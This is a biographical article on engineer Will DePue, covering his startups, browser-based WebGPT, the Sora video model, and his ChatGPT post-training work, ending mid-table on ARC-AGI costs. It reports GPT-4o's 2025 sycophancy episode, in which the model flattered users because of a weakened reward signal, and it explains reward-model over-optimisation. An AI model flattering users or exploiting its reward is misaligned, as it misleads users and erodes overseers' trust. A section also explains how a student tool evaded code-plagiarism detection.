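# Will DePue: independent projects, OpenAI's Sora team and public profile

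## Startups and independent projects, 2020 to 2023

Will DePue is an American engineer and researcher, born in Seattle in 2003. He worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from July 2023 until 2026, mainly on Sora, a model that generates video from a written description, and then on the models inside ChatGPT. Before that he founded two startups, sold one of them while he was a student at the University of Michigan, dropped out, and released a run of small technical projects. In outline:

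- 2020–2021: Thrive.fyi, a messaging product for high schools
- 2021–2022: DeepResearch, also listed as altr.fyi, an analytics service for online communities, which the company Commsor bought in February 2022
- 2022 to early 2023: work at Commsor, and on the side Plagiarism.fyi and the Hyperlocal messenger
- April to June 2023: WebGPT, the Alexandria Index and a computer built inside the design program Figma
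- July 2023: start at OpenAI
- 2026: departure from OpenAI

The fullest source for this period is DePue's personal website, which is his own account. He seems to have written most entries at the time and not updated them, so the version online in October 2026 still promises a research paper for mid-2023. He has also removed some entries. In September 2025 he still listed an interactive guide to chess engines and several computers he had built inside Minecraft, which he credited with teaching him computer architecture. The main press profile, Analytics India Magazine's *Meet the College Dropout Who Helped OpenAI Build Sora* (2024), relies heavily on a podcast interview with him, so it adds little confirmation where it agrees with his website. The code he published, the launch pages, and the people who bought or wrote about his work are better checks.

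### Thrive.fyi and DeepResearch

DePue started Thrive.fyi in high school. The idea was that email is a bad way for teachers to reach students and instant messaging would work better. He writes that he raised money, hired two engineers and launched the product. Analytics India Magazine wrongly calls Thrive.fyi a Discord bot, probably confusing it with his next company.

DePue's company DeepResearch, which is unrelated to the ChatGPT feature of the same name, grew out of his work with data from Discord, a chat platform on which communities run their own "servers". Discord offers an API, an interface through which outside programs can request data, and DePue found it surprisingly permissive. He downloaded message data from the server of the Gen Z Mafia, a community of young builders that he helped run, and mapped the relationships between its members. People liked the maps, and he recruited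 three friends to turn the Python script on his own machine into a product. It had an overview page on a community's health, and relationship maps that he says worked for communities of more than 500,000 members. His caption dates the first map to September 2021, which doesn't quite fit his statement that he started the company in high school, since he graduated that year. The company may have begun as something broader.

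DePue writes in one place that DeepResearch analysed 36 million unique users in its first six months, and in another that it had 2.5 million "tracked users". He doesn't define either term, but neither figure is a count of customers. The larger one probably includes everyone who ever appeared in a scan, and the smaller one only members of communities that the service followed over time. His figure of 100 million stored data points fits this reading, because it averages fewer than three for each of the 36 million people.

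DePue says that Commsor made its offer less than six months after he incorporated ALTR and that the deal closed in February 2022. He calls it a "seven-figure acquisition" of a business that had raised no outside money. GeekWire, reporting on another of Commsor's purchases, described it as a New York company, founded in 2019, that helped businesses manage online communities. In *Commsor Acquires ALTR to Help Communities Create Multi-dimensional Experiences*, an undated post on the company's blog, Reddin confirms the sale and names four founders: DePue, Dexter Barahona-Molina, Santiago Arredondo and Naren Gaurav. Reddin gives no price or user numbers, so DePue is the only source for the "seven-figure" price.

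Reddin's post also describes a rather different product, which Commsor renamed Mithril and pitched mostly as a way into "Web3", a then-fashionable label for online services built on blockchains. Data for Discord communities was one part of the offer. DePue writes that he spent the following year bringing the product to large customers, but it is hard to tell how that went. Commsor has since announced its sale to a company called The Swarm and is winding down its product.

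### Plagiarism.fyi and Hyperlocal

Plagiarism.fyi, which DePue describes as a one-week project, was a tool to help students get past MOSS, a free Stanford program that flags suspicious similarities between pieces of code. *How code plagiarism checking works and how to beat it*, DePue's accompanying article, explains the weak point of such checkers. A college may hold years of old submissions, and comparing each new one with all of them line by line would take too long. The checker therefore reduces each file to a "fingerprint", a set of numbers calculated from stretches of the code, and compares only the fingerprints. Code that does the same thing but produces different fingerprints escapes detection.

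The obvious objection to the site is that it is a cheating tool. DePue acknowledged "serious ethical concerns" but stands by it. He argued that the site was a more constructive way to disclose a weakness others had already heard about, that its name was satire, and that every user was "quietly" contributing to a dataset for building a better checker. His defense would be stronger if the better checker had appeared, but his website still lists the new system and its paper as due in "early to mid 2023". Because users contributed "quietly", students who came for help with cheating may also not have understood that they were supplying research data.

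Hyperlocal was meant to let phones pass text messages to one another over Bluetooth when war, disaster or a government shutdown took down the internet. Each phone in this kind of mesh network can relay messages for others, so a message can travel beyond the range of a single phone. DePue says he led the project from start to finish for InternetActivism, a small non-profit. Some outside evidence suggests that it worked at least once. The newsletter Arena Studios reproduced a post of 3 March 2023 in which Avi Schiffmann, who worked with the group, reported sending a text to a friend about 500 feet away with the phone in airplane mode. That report falls far short of showing that the system was "uncensorable, untraceable, and universal", as DePue describes it. He also mentions partnerships with humanitarian groups and governments, but names none.

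### WebGPT

By DePue's descriptions, nothing up to this point involved a language model, meaning a program trained on text to predict the next piece of text. DeepResearch called an outside API, but it was Discord's. WebGPT, from April 2023, was his first project to run a language model, and it ran the model directly on the user's own computer, without sending text to OpenAI or anyone else. (OpenAI had itself used the name WebGPT in 2021, for an unrelated research model.)

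He picked the project because it would force him to learn how GPT models work. They are transformers, neural networks whose main feature is that each piece of a text can draw information from the pieces before it. DePue published his version as *WebGPT*, a code repository with two models included: the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and a toy model trained on Shakespeare that he calls severely undertrained. The user types the beginning of a text, and the program continues it.

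1. A tokenizer chops the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each one for an ID number. DePue copied this part from an existing JavaScript version of the GPT-3 tokenizer.
2. The program looks up an embedding for each ID. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents meaning, arranged so that similar things get similar lists. It adds information about where in the text the token stands.
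3. The lists pass through a stack of identical transformer blocks, twelve of them in the smallest GPT-2. Each block has an attention step, in which every token's list takes in a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens, and then a small network that processes each list separately.
4. The program compares the final list for the last token with every token in the vocabulary. This gives about 50,000 scores, one for each possible next token.
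5. It keeps the highest-scoring candidates, turns their scores into probabilities and draws one at random according to those odds.
6. It adds the chosen token to the text and goes round again.

Larger and newer models work in much the same way. Lecture notes from Oakland University trace the process through a model with 36 blocks and 2,880 numbers per token.

Nearly all the work in steps 3 and 4 is multiplying large grids of numbers, which a graphics chip does far faster than an ordinary processor. Web pages had long been able to use that chip through WebGL, but only for drawing. Intel explains that a programmer who wanted to do arithmetic with WebGL had to express it as drawing coloured triangles and store the data in image textures. WebGPU, which arrived in Chrome in spring 2023, allows general calculations. DePue's roughly 1,500 lines of JavaScript only ran a model that was already trained.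 They loaded its weights (the numbers it had learned in training), handled the tokens, and sent the graphics chip the instructions for each operation in the right order.

For comparison, Rickard's *Implementing LLMs in the Browser* lists nanoGPT, a well-known teaching version of GPT, at 369 lines. But nanoGPT is written in Python on top of a large library that already contains the graphics-chip routines, which DePue had to write himself. He credits the video lectures of Andrej Karpathy, the researcher who wrote nanoGPT, and says he used some of nanoGPT's code.

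*WebGPT* became faster as DePue developed it, according to the speeds he recorded. An early copy took about 130 milliseconds per token with the smallest GPT-2 on a 2020 Mac laptop, and DePue guessed there that optimisation could make it "500% faster, if not more". The later version took 30 milliseconds, a bit more than four times as fast and faster than a person reads. A model with 775 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) took 120 milliseconds, while one with 1.5 billion took a second per token and was unstable. The problems on his to-do list, headed "Fixing Stupid Decisions", include a cache that was meant to save the program from repeating earlier attention calculations but for some reason wasn't speeding it up properly.

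At least one other language model ran in a browser before WebGPT. Willison (2023), in *Web LLM runs the vicuna-7b Large Language Model entirely in your browser*, tried Web LLM on 16 April, four days before DePue's repository was created, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code. Web LLM ran a model of about seven billion parameters, some nine times the largest that WebGPT handled comfortably. The advantage of DePue's version was that people could read its code. He offered it as a proof of concept and a teaching aid, and about 3,800 GitHub users have starred the repository, which shows interest but is more like bookmarking it than using it. His statement that he built it in under two weeks, knowing nothing about transformers beforehand, is harder to check, though the repository's creation date is consistent with it.

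### The Alexandria Index

The Alexandria Index followed a month later. It was a plan to compute embeddings for large public collections of text and give them away, beginning with arXiv, the free online archive of scientific papers. In WebGPT each token has an embedding, but a model can also produce one for a whole sentence or paragraph. A program can then search by meaning, by computing an embedding for the query and finding the stored texts whose embeddings are closest to it. Stevens (2023), in *Improving Research Methods*, gives the example of a search for "dog" that brings up much the same results as a search for "puppy". The index went up on 27 May 2023, according to Product Hunt's *The Alexandria Index* (2023), a page on a site where people announce new products.

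DePue describes the release as embeddings for "every research paper" on arXiv, with over 4 million items, 600 million tokens and 3.07 billion vector dimensions. The embeddings cover titles and abstracts, not full papers. The launch announcement, preserved in hunted.space's *The Alexandria Index*, lists two downloads, one of titles (6 gigabytes) and one of abstracts (8 gigabytes). The token count also rules out full papers, since it averages about 150 tokens per item, or around a hundred words, and a full paper usually runs to thousands.

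The 4 million "items" must count each paper twice, once for its title and once for its abstract, so there were about 2 million papers. The other figures are consistent with this. Dividing 3.07 billion values by 4 million items gives 768 values per item, and 2 million lists of 768 numbers, at the usual four bytes per number, take up about 6 gigabytes. The extra 2 gigabytes in the second file would be about right for the text of the abstracts, if the file included it.

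InstructorXL, a freely available model, probably produced the lists. They closely match two datasets in *Common Datasets in Snapshot Format*, practice data that the database company Qdrant offers its customers. One dataset covers arXiv titles and the other arXiv abstracts, each with about 2.3 million entries of 768 values. Qdrant's datasets were computed with InstructorXL, which takes a short instruction along with each text, in this case to represent a paper's title or abstract for retrieval. Qdrant doesn't mention Alexandria, so the link is inferred. If it is correct, DePue and his collaborators ran the embedding model themselves. The lists are unlikely to have come from OpenAI's standard embedding service, which returned 1,536 numbers per text at the time. InstructorXL is related to the GPT models, but it outputs a list of numbers instead of text.

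At the announcement's quoted rate of $1 per 100 million tokens, the whole arXiv release would have cost about $6 to compute. This supports DePue's stated reason for doing it, that he was surprised something so cheap and useful didn't already exist. The announcement also equates 100 million tokens with ten Bibles, but the correct number is closer to a hundred.

Stevens credits the dataset to the Macrocosm Consortium, "an international AI research organization", and the announcement mentions building an organisation around the idea. It promised arXiv search within a week, further datasets in law and medicine, and an AI research assistant. DePue announced a second release in June, which Analytics India Magazine describes as more than ten religious texts totalling over 15 million tokens. His website still lists the search products as coming "in the following weeks".

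### A computer inside Figma

Designers use Figma to design the screens of apps and websites and to make prototypes, which are mock-ups where clicking a button leads to another screen. At its Config conference in June 2023, the company added variables, which store a value, and conditionals, which make an action depend on that value. Charlie Deets, who led the work, says in Lovers Magazine's *Charlie Deets* (2023) that the aim was to let designers make realistic prototypes without the tangle of connections they used to need.

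Stored values and "if this, then that" rules are most of what a computer requires, and DePue writes that he stayed up until six in the morning to be the first to build one in Figma. A screenshot on his website is dated 25 June, a few days after the conference opened. He called the project FIGMA-OS and built it using only Figma's own features, with no language model or outside API.

It is a very small computer. It works with 8-bit numbers, has 512 bits (64 bytes) of working memory and 16 bytes for the program, and supports 16 kinds of instruction. Its clock ticks ten times a second, compared with billions of times a second for a laptop. DePue arranged the memory as a binary tree, presumably so that the machine could find any of its 64 bytes through a series of yes-or-no choices. Six choices are enough because each one halves the number of bytes left.

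He calls the machine Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Strictly, the definition requires unlimited memory, which no physical machine has, so people usually ignore that requirement when they apply the term to real computers. Ignoring it matters little for a laptop but more for this machine, because hardly any useful program would fit in 64 bytes. It is fairer to say that the machine's instructions are general enough for any computation and that only its memory size limits it.

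The design newsletter issue *Config Recaps. Variables. Advanced Prototyping* covered FIGMA-OS about a week after the new features came out. It confirms that the project existed and that DePue had explained it in public, but its specifications and the word "first" come from his own description. It also mentions that Willy Wu, who worked at Figma, had been building a similar machine at the same time, along with a plugin to translate small programs written in the programming language C so that the machine could run them, so if DePue was first, it was by days at most. He started at OpenAI the following month.

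## Joining OpenAI and working on Sora

DePue joined OpenAI in July 2023 through its residency, a six-month programme for people moving into AI research from another field. He had no degree, and the AI projects he could show were only a few months old. According to Analytics India Magazine, he got in by texting almost everyone he knew, and he didn't care which position he took as long as he learned something.

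DePue's lack of a degree was less of an obstacle than it might seem, because the residency has no formal education or work requirements. Jacqueline Hehir, who runs it, says so in an information session posted by OpenAI (2025). The technical bar is high, and the interviews test mathematics and programming. Hehir looks for people who have built prototypes or open-source software, and she likes to browse applicants' personal websites. WebGPT, the project that taught DePue how transformers work, suited that kind of application. But Hehir mostly wants people with somewhat established research careers in fields such as physics or neuroscience, which made DePue a less typical candidate. She was speaking more than a year after he started, so the criteria may have been different in 2023.

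Each resident joins a research team and works closely with a mentor for the first two or three months. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) reports that residents are paid at an annual rate of $210,000 and that nearly all who perform well get a permanent offer. DePue presumably got one, because he stayed for almost three years.

His first work there was on the safety and testing of models, by Analytics India Magazine's account, which lists four things:

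- reducing jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers its developers trained it to refuse
- reducing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of the user's
- evaluating capabilities, or testing what a model can do
- fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples

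The magazine doesn't mention a particular model or result, and DePue's website doesn't cover this period. It is also unclear when he moved to Sora. He was an author of the Sora report by 15 February 2024, seven months after he started, so he probably moved during the residency or very soon after it.

### How the first Sora worked

Sora was OpenAI's first text-to-video model and could produce up to a minute of high-definition video. The main source on how it worked is OpenAI's technical report *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), which explains the general method but leaves out the model and implementation details that outsiders would need to rebuild Sora.

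A minute of full-HD video at 30 frames a second has about 11 billion colour values, far too many for a transformer to handle directly. OpenAI therefore trained a separate network to compress video into a much smaller set of numbers, both within each frame and across time. Sora works only on this compressed version, which a matching network, the decoder, turns back into pixels.

The program then cuts the compressed video into "spacetime patches", small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short stretch of time. Sora uses patches the way a language model uses tokens. A still image is a video with one frame, so the model can learn from images too. It can also learn from videos of any length or shape, because a longer or wider video has more patches. Earlier systems usually cropped everything to a standard size. For comparison, OpenAI trained a version of the model on square crops.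 That version sometimes made videos with the subject partly out of view, while Sora framed its subjects better.

Sora is a diffusion model, unlike GPT models, which generate one token at a time. In training, it receives a caption and patches of real video mixed with random noise, and learns to predict the clean patches. To make a new video, it starts with a grid of pure noise, then repeatedly predicts what the clean video might look like and removes a little of the noise. OpenAI calls Sora a "diffusion transformer" because the network that makes these predictions is a transformer.

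The model works on many frames at a time, so it can keep the whole clip consistent. In *Sora*, the page that introduced the model, OpenAI says this solved the problem of keeping a subject the same when it briefly goes out of view.

OpenAI trained a separate model to write highly detailed descriptions and used it to caption every video in Sora's training set. Users tend to type much shorter prompts, so a GPT model first expanded them into long, detailed captions like those Sora was trained on.

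The report's main finding is that video quality improved markedly as training computation grew. OpenAI showed this by comparing videos made at different points in training from the same prompts and starting noise. Sora also developed abilities that nobody had built in. Scenes stayed consistent in three dimensions as the camera moved, and people often persisted after something blocked them from view. A painter could leave brush strokes that stayed on the canvas. When a prompt mentioned Minecraft, Sora could render the game's world and control the player at the same time. OpenAI called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale" and concluded that larger video models were a promising path to general simulators of the physical world.

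That is a big conclusion to draw from sample videos. The report describes its evaluation as qualitative and doesn't measure how often Sora got these things right. It does acknowledge that glass didn't shatter properly, objects appeared from nowhere, and long videos could become incoherent. The launch page adds that Sora confused left and right and had trouble following a specific camera path. The report's successes include a man leaving bite marks in a burger, but the launch page's failures include a person biting a cookie without leaving a mark. Sora had evidently learned what eating usually looks like but didn't reliably track how eating changes the food.

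Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, thought the whole approach was a mistake. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the "GPT-1 of video"*, he argued that a model can cope with uncertainty about what comes next in text because text has a finite number of symbols, but video is continuous and has vastly more possible continuations. He considered it wasteful and hopeless to understand the world by generating pixels. Sora's compression removes some of that waste, but the compressed version must still hold enough detail to rebuild the picture, so it doesn't really answer his objection. Two of Sora's developers, Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, disagreed. They called Sora "the GPT-1 of video", after OpenAI's first GPT model of 2018, and expected larger versions to fix many of its faults.

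### What the credits show

The technical report lists DePue fourth of its thirteen authors, after Tim Brooks, Bill Peebles and Connor Holmes. He was seven months into the job, and his high placement may be partly due to alphabetical order. After the first three names, the next five run in order of surname from DePue to Taylor, and the four after that from Luhman to Wang. OpenAI seems to have sorted the authors into groups, with DePue first in his because of his surname. The launch page also lists him, between Troy Luhman and Yufei Guo, but that run of names is sorted by first name, so his position there doesn't indicate his share of the work.

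*Sora 2 is here*, OpenAI's announcement of the September 2025 model, lists DePue fourteenth of 26 people under "Research". He isn't in the separate list of leaders.

DePue describes himself on his website as a "core contributor" to both Sora and Sora 2. An earlier version of the site, from when he was still working on video generation, said only "I contributed to Sora". OpenAI's Sora 2 credits have no "core contributor" category, so the phrase is his own. It is reasonable for the first Sora, which had a small group of authors, but his part in Sora 2 is harder to judge. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's Will Depue on the Ghibli explosion, the Fiverr eval* (2025), a summary of an interview from 1 April 2025, six months before Sora 2 came out, describes him as working on post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers. He may have contributed to Sora 2 before he moved, or kept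 helping afterwards, but the credits don't give dates.

Brooks and Peebles, not DePue, led Sora, and OpenAI asks people to cite the technical report as "Brooks, Peebles, et al." Brooks later left for Google DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*. The Sora 2 credits list Peebles as the leader for Sora, a role he held until he left OpenAI in April 2026.

The list of credits also doesn't show who had which idea. The technical report's references trace several of Sora's main methods to earlier work by other people. Peebles had published the diffusion transformer with Saining Xie, and the detailed captions came from the team behind DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator. Combining these methods and making them work for video at a large scale could have been most of the effort, and OpenAI hasn't said how the team divided that work.

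### The samples he made

The most specific evidence of DePue's work is a set of videos on his website that he says he created with Sora. The videos are of three kinds, each using a different way of controlling a diffusion model.

For the first, he began with a Sora-generated clip of a car climbing a mountain road and passing through a tunnel. He moved it to a jungle and to a desert like Joshua Tree, and remade it in pixel-art and medieval styles, while the car's movement stayed the same. He used SDEdit, a method that Chenlin Meng and colleagues published in 2021, and what he calls "some prompting tricks". A diffusion model normally starts from pure noise. With SDEdit, the user adds just enough noise to an existing video to wipe out fine detail but keep the overall layout and motion. The model then removes the noise using a new prompt, so it fills in jungle where there used to be mountain.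 The scene hardly changes if the user adds too little noise, and the original movement disappears if they add too much.

The second sample animates a still image from DALL·E 3 through inpainting, in which part of the result is fixed and the model fills in the rest. DePue fixed the image as the first frame, and Sora generated the frames that followed. OpenAI hasn't published exactly how Sora did this. The usual technique is to put the known part back at every step of noise removal, with a matching amount of noise, so that the model keeps adjusting the rest to fit it.

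The third is a mountain-bike ride that loops forever. DePue took the start of a Sora-generated video and fixed it at both the beginning and the end of a new one. Sora had to invent a middle that led back to where the ride began, so a viewer who watches it on repeat shouldn't see a cut. (On his website there is a visible skip, which he blames on Notion, the service that hosts the page.)

The technical report also demonstrates animating DALL·E images, restyling video with SDEdit and making seamless loops. This fits DePue's account, though the report's text doesn't include credits for individual samples. He mentions that he made the bike video "when working on video inpainting", the closest he comes to naming a part of Sora that he worked on. The samples show that he was skilled at steering the model, but they are weaker evidence about who built it.

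### The 1X report

In June 2024, Analytics India Magazine reported that DePue was "possibly joining 1X", a robotics company that OpenAI had helped to fund. As support, it cited only someone else's post on X. The magazine suggested that he might be leaving because he believed young people should explore many options instead of committing to one thing for a long time, but it didn't quote him on 1X.

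Nothing in the later record suggests that he went to 1X. He was at OpenAI at the time of the April 2025 interview, and his website gives his time there as nearly three years and doesn't mention 1X. He may have turned down an offer, but there is no evidence for that either.

### Sora 2 and the end of Sora

For most of 2024, only testers and selected artists and filmmakers could use Sora. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 December with Sora Turbo, a much faster model than the one from February (*Sora is here*, 2024).

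Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025, with speech and sound effects. OpenAI said it was also better at physics. In earlier video models, a basketball that missed the hoop might jump into it anyway to match the prompt, whereas in Sora 2 it bounced off the backboard. The company compared Sora 2 to GPT-3.5, the generation of language models behind the first ChatGPT.

OpenAI launched Sora 2 with a social app, also called Sora, where people could share generated videos and, after making a short recording, add themselves or their friends to them. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) called it OpenAI's biggest attempt yet to turn its AI tools into a social experience. The app topped Apple's download chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. By January 2026, downloads had fallen 45%, according to TechCrunch figures cited in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue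 Sora video app*.

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down. It didn't explain why in its farewell message to users, but it told Axios that it wanted to narrow its focus and its use of staff and computing power. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026), citing The Information, reported that chief executive Sam Altman had told employees the closure would free up resources for the next generation of models. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, as relayed in *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, OpenAI wanted to move the resources to more profitable investments.

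These reasons are connected, because computing power was scarce across the industry and Sora used a lot of it without earning much. The Next Web, without giving a source, puts the running cost at roughly $1 million a day and the number of users at about a million at its peak, later falling below 500,000. If those figures are about right, Sora cost at least a dollar per user per day. OpenAI had launched the app for free, and its only stated plan for making money was to charge for extra videos when demand was too high.

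The closure also ended an agreement under which Disney was going to license more than 200 characters for AI videos and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. No money had changed hands. Peebles announced his departure on 17 April, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for Sora's API. OpenAI said the research team would continue to work on simulating the world, now with the aim of advancing robotics.

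Sora may still return in another form. In October 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to let a startup adapt the model and sell it to filmmakers. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, names the startup's founders as Peebles, the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. OpenAI would receive a stake in the company, but the two sides hadn't settled whether the startup would get Sora's weights.

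## ChatGPT models, the superintelligence project and departure

By April 2025 DePue had moved from Sora to post-training. He writes on his website that he helped train "lots of models for ChatGPT", including o3 and o4-mini, a few of the main versions of GPT-4o, and GPT-5 with and without its "thinking" mode. There is less evidence for this work than for his work on Sora. The April 2025 interview supports his claim to have worked on post-training, but not the list of models. DePue doesn't say how much he contributed to any of them.

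### Post-training and reward models

OpenAI trains a model like GPT-4o in two broad stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. After pre-training alone, a model only continues the text it receives, as GPT-2 did in WebGPT, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training teaches it to answer questions, reason through problems, refuse some requests and use tools such as web search.

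Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. For a mathematics problem, a program can check the answer. No program can check whether a letter of condolence is any good, so for tasks like that developers train a second model, the reward model, to do the scoring:

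1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. From many such choices, the reward model learns to give each answer a number, with higher numbers for the answers people prefer. In the usual method, the gap between two numbers gives the odds. With no gap, people are equally likely to pick either answer, and with a gap of one point they should pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.
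4. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores, and nobody has to read each new answer.

Step 4 causes problems because a reward model only estimates what people like. A language model trained hard against that estimate tends to produce outputs that the estimate rates too highly. Even a perfect estimate would reproduce the flaws in how people judge.

DePue says much of his work went into "improving the RM [reward model] performance of our reasoning models". Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, write out long reasoning before they answer. He probably means that their answers scored badly with reward models, because he calls this a long-standing limit on the use of the o-series in ChatGPT. The cause may be that their training relied on problems with checkable answers, which rewards a model for being right but not for being pleasant to read.

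According to DePue, getting to GPT-5 took many rounds of improving the model's intelligence, how well it matched the typical user's preferences, its safety and its use of tools, all together. Improving one of these can make another worse. DePue mentions that users love emojis, which is harmless enough, but "unfortunately the users love sycophancy too", which he counts as a safety issue. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Training that puts more weight on user preferences can produce a model that users rate highly but that gives them worse advice.

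He enjoyed the work. He thought post-training was full of easy improvements that nobody had made yet, and that the product was limited mainly by research.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

OpenAI ran into this problem publicly on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

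A few days later, OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Results from its standard tests looked fine, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and decided to release the model.

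The company then said that behaviour or personality problems could block a launch even when its metrics looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and offer users an optional early trial. With GPT-5 that August, it also changed the training, scoring sample answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. On the company's own sycophancy test, where lower is better, the standard GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145.

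DePue says he is "likely most proud of the sycophancy response work I led". The evidence that he led it is his own statement. He gives no date for the work, but it probably followed the April update. He adds that an exploratory research project proved very useful in practice and completely changed "our scientific understanding of a problem", but that he can't share more. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge such a large scientific claim without the method or a result. He also doesn't say which versions of GPT-4o he had helped train, so it is unclear whether he worked on the one that OpenAI withdrew.

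### o3 and ARC-AGI

DePue gives a much more detailed account of ARC-AGI, and in this case an outside organisation published figures. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles devised by the researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but language models struggled with them. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a report from ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test.

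By DePue's account, sceptics took those scores as proof that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) wasn't coming, while nearly everyone in OpenAI research dismissed the test as trivial to solve. He thinks his colleagues badly underestimated how much attention a good score would get. Around October 2024 he started an internal chat channel about adding the public training puzzles to OpenAI's reinforcement learning data. A colleague added them as plain text, and the score jumped to about 45%.

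DePue thinks the 45% was many times the best result at the time. That is true compared with GPT-4o, but ARC Prize notes that basic brute-force search had reached as much as 50% years earlier. DePue also doesn't say which puzzles the 45% refers to.

The team then added the puzzles to the main o3 training run and "pretty much forgot about it". Later another colleague, Rhythm Garg, sent him a chart showing about 75%, and the finished model reached 88%. These figures are very close to the 75.7% and 87.5% that ARC Prize published in December 2024, when it tested an early o3 on 100 puzzles that it keeps off the internet.

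But the two accounts explain the gap differently. DePue says the score rose because the model finished training. ARC Prize got its two scores by running o3 with different amounts of computation, with six attempts at each puzzle for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher. The published token counts work out to about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Garg's chart may have shown an unfinished model that happened to score 75%, or DePue may have combined the two stories in memory.

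He also describes 88% as three points above the "AGI" score. That score, 85%, was the threshold for the competition's Grand Prize, which also required an efficient, open-source system. ARC Prize wrote in the same report that passing the test "does not equate to achieving AGI" and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles.

His story is most informative about the training data. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested o3 on 75% of the public training set, about 300 puzzles, and gave no further details. Outsiders argued over whether the model had merely read the puzzles along with its other training data or had practised solving them. If DePue remembers correctly, it had practised. The rules allow this, since the training set exists for that purpose, and an OpenAI employee said at the time that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data. It is harder to reconcile with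 Sam Altman's remark at the launch, partly inaudible on the recording, that OpenAI had targeted the benchmark but hadn't done specific work on it. A dedicated channel and dataset seem to be specific work, even if only a small amount.

It also makes o3's score hard to compare with GPT-4o's 5%. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version of o3 trained without the puzzles, so it couldn't tell how much they had helped.

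The o3 released to the public in April 2025 did worse. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for the result to count. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles introduced that March, it stayed below 3%.

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December, so the lower score doesn't show that the December score was fake. The released model had less computation available for each answer, could take in images, and had not been trained directly on the puzzles. OpenAI had also tuned it for chat and other products, the kind of post-training that DePue worked on. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and the published results don't separate their effects.

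### The argument about cost

Critics of the December result objected to its cost, which people estimated at about $3,000 per puzzle. DePue replied that it didn't cost that much and that the complaint was "really dumb" anyway. He argues that AI advances by pushing top performance as far as possible, regardless of cost, and that efficiency comes later. He cites GPT-3 and GPT-4, which were enormously expensive at first, though he says a laptop could run an equally capable model two years later.

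The $3,000 figure was an estimate. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quotes a cost of $6,677 for running o3 on 400 public puzzles in the cheaper mode, or about $17 each. The expensive mode used roughly 172 times as much computation, which gives about $2,900 per puzzle. In spring 2025 ARC Prize switched to the prices of a costlier OpenAI model, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that its estimate rose to possibly $30,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price, and the current figures are $26 per puzzle for the 75.7% score and $4,560 for the 87.5% score. For comparison, ARC Prize was paying people about $5 per puzzle.

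All of these figures are what a customer would pay for that many tokens. OpenAI presumably paid less to run the model, so DePue may be right that it didn't spend $3,000 a puzzle. He gives no figure of his own.

Later results mostly support his larger point. In December 2025, a year after the o3 test, ARC Prize found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on the original ARC-AGI at $11.64 per puzzle. That is slightly better than o3's score, for about 1/390 of the price.

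Costs have fallen even further in the annual ARC Prize competition. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won this year's ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24.03% the year before. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, competition entries can spend at most $50 on computation for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. In 2024, ARC Prize expected o3 to score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with high computation.

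| System | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early o3, 6 attempts (2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | about $26 |
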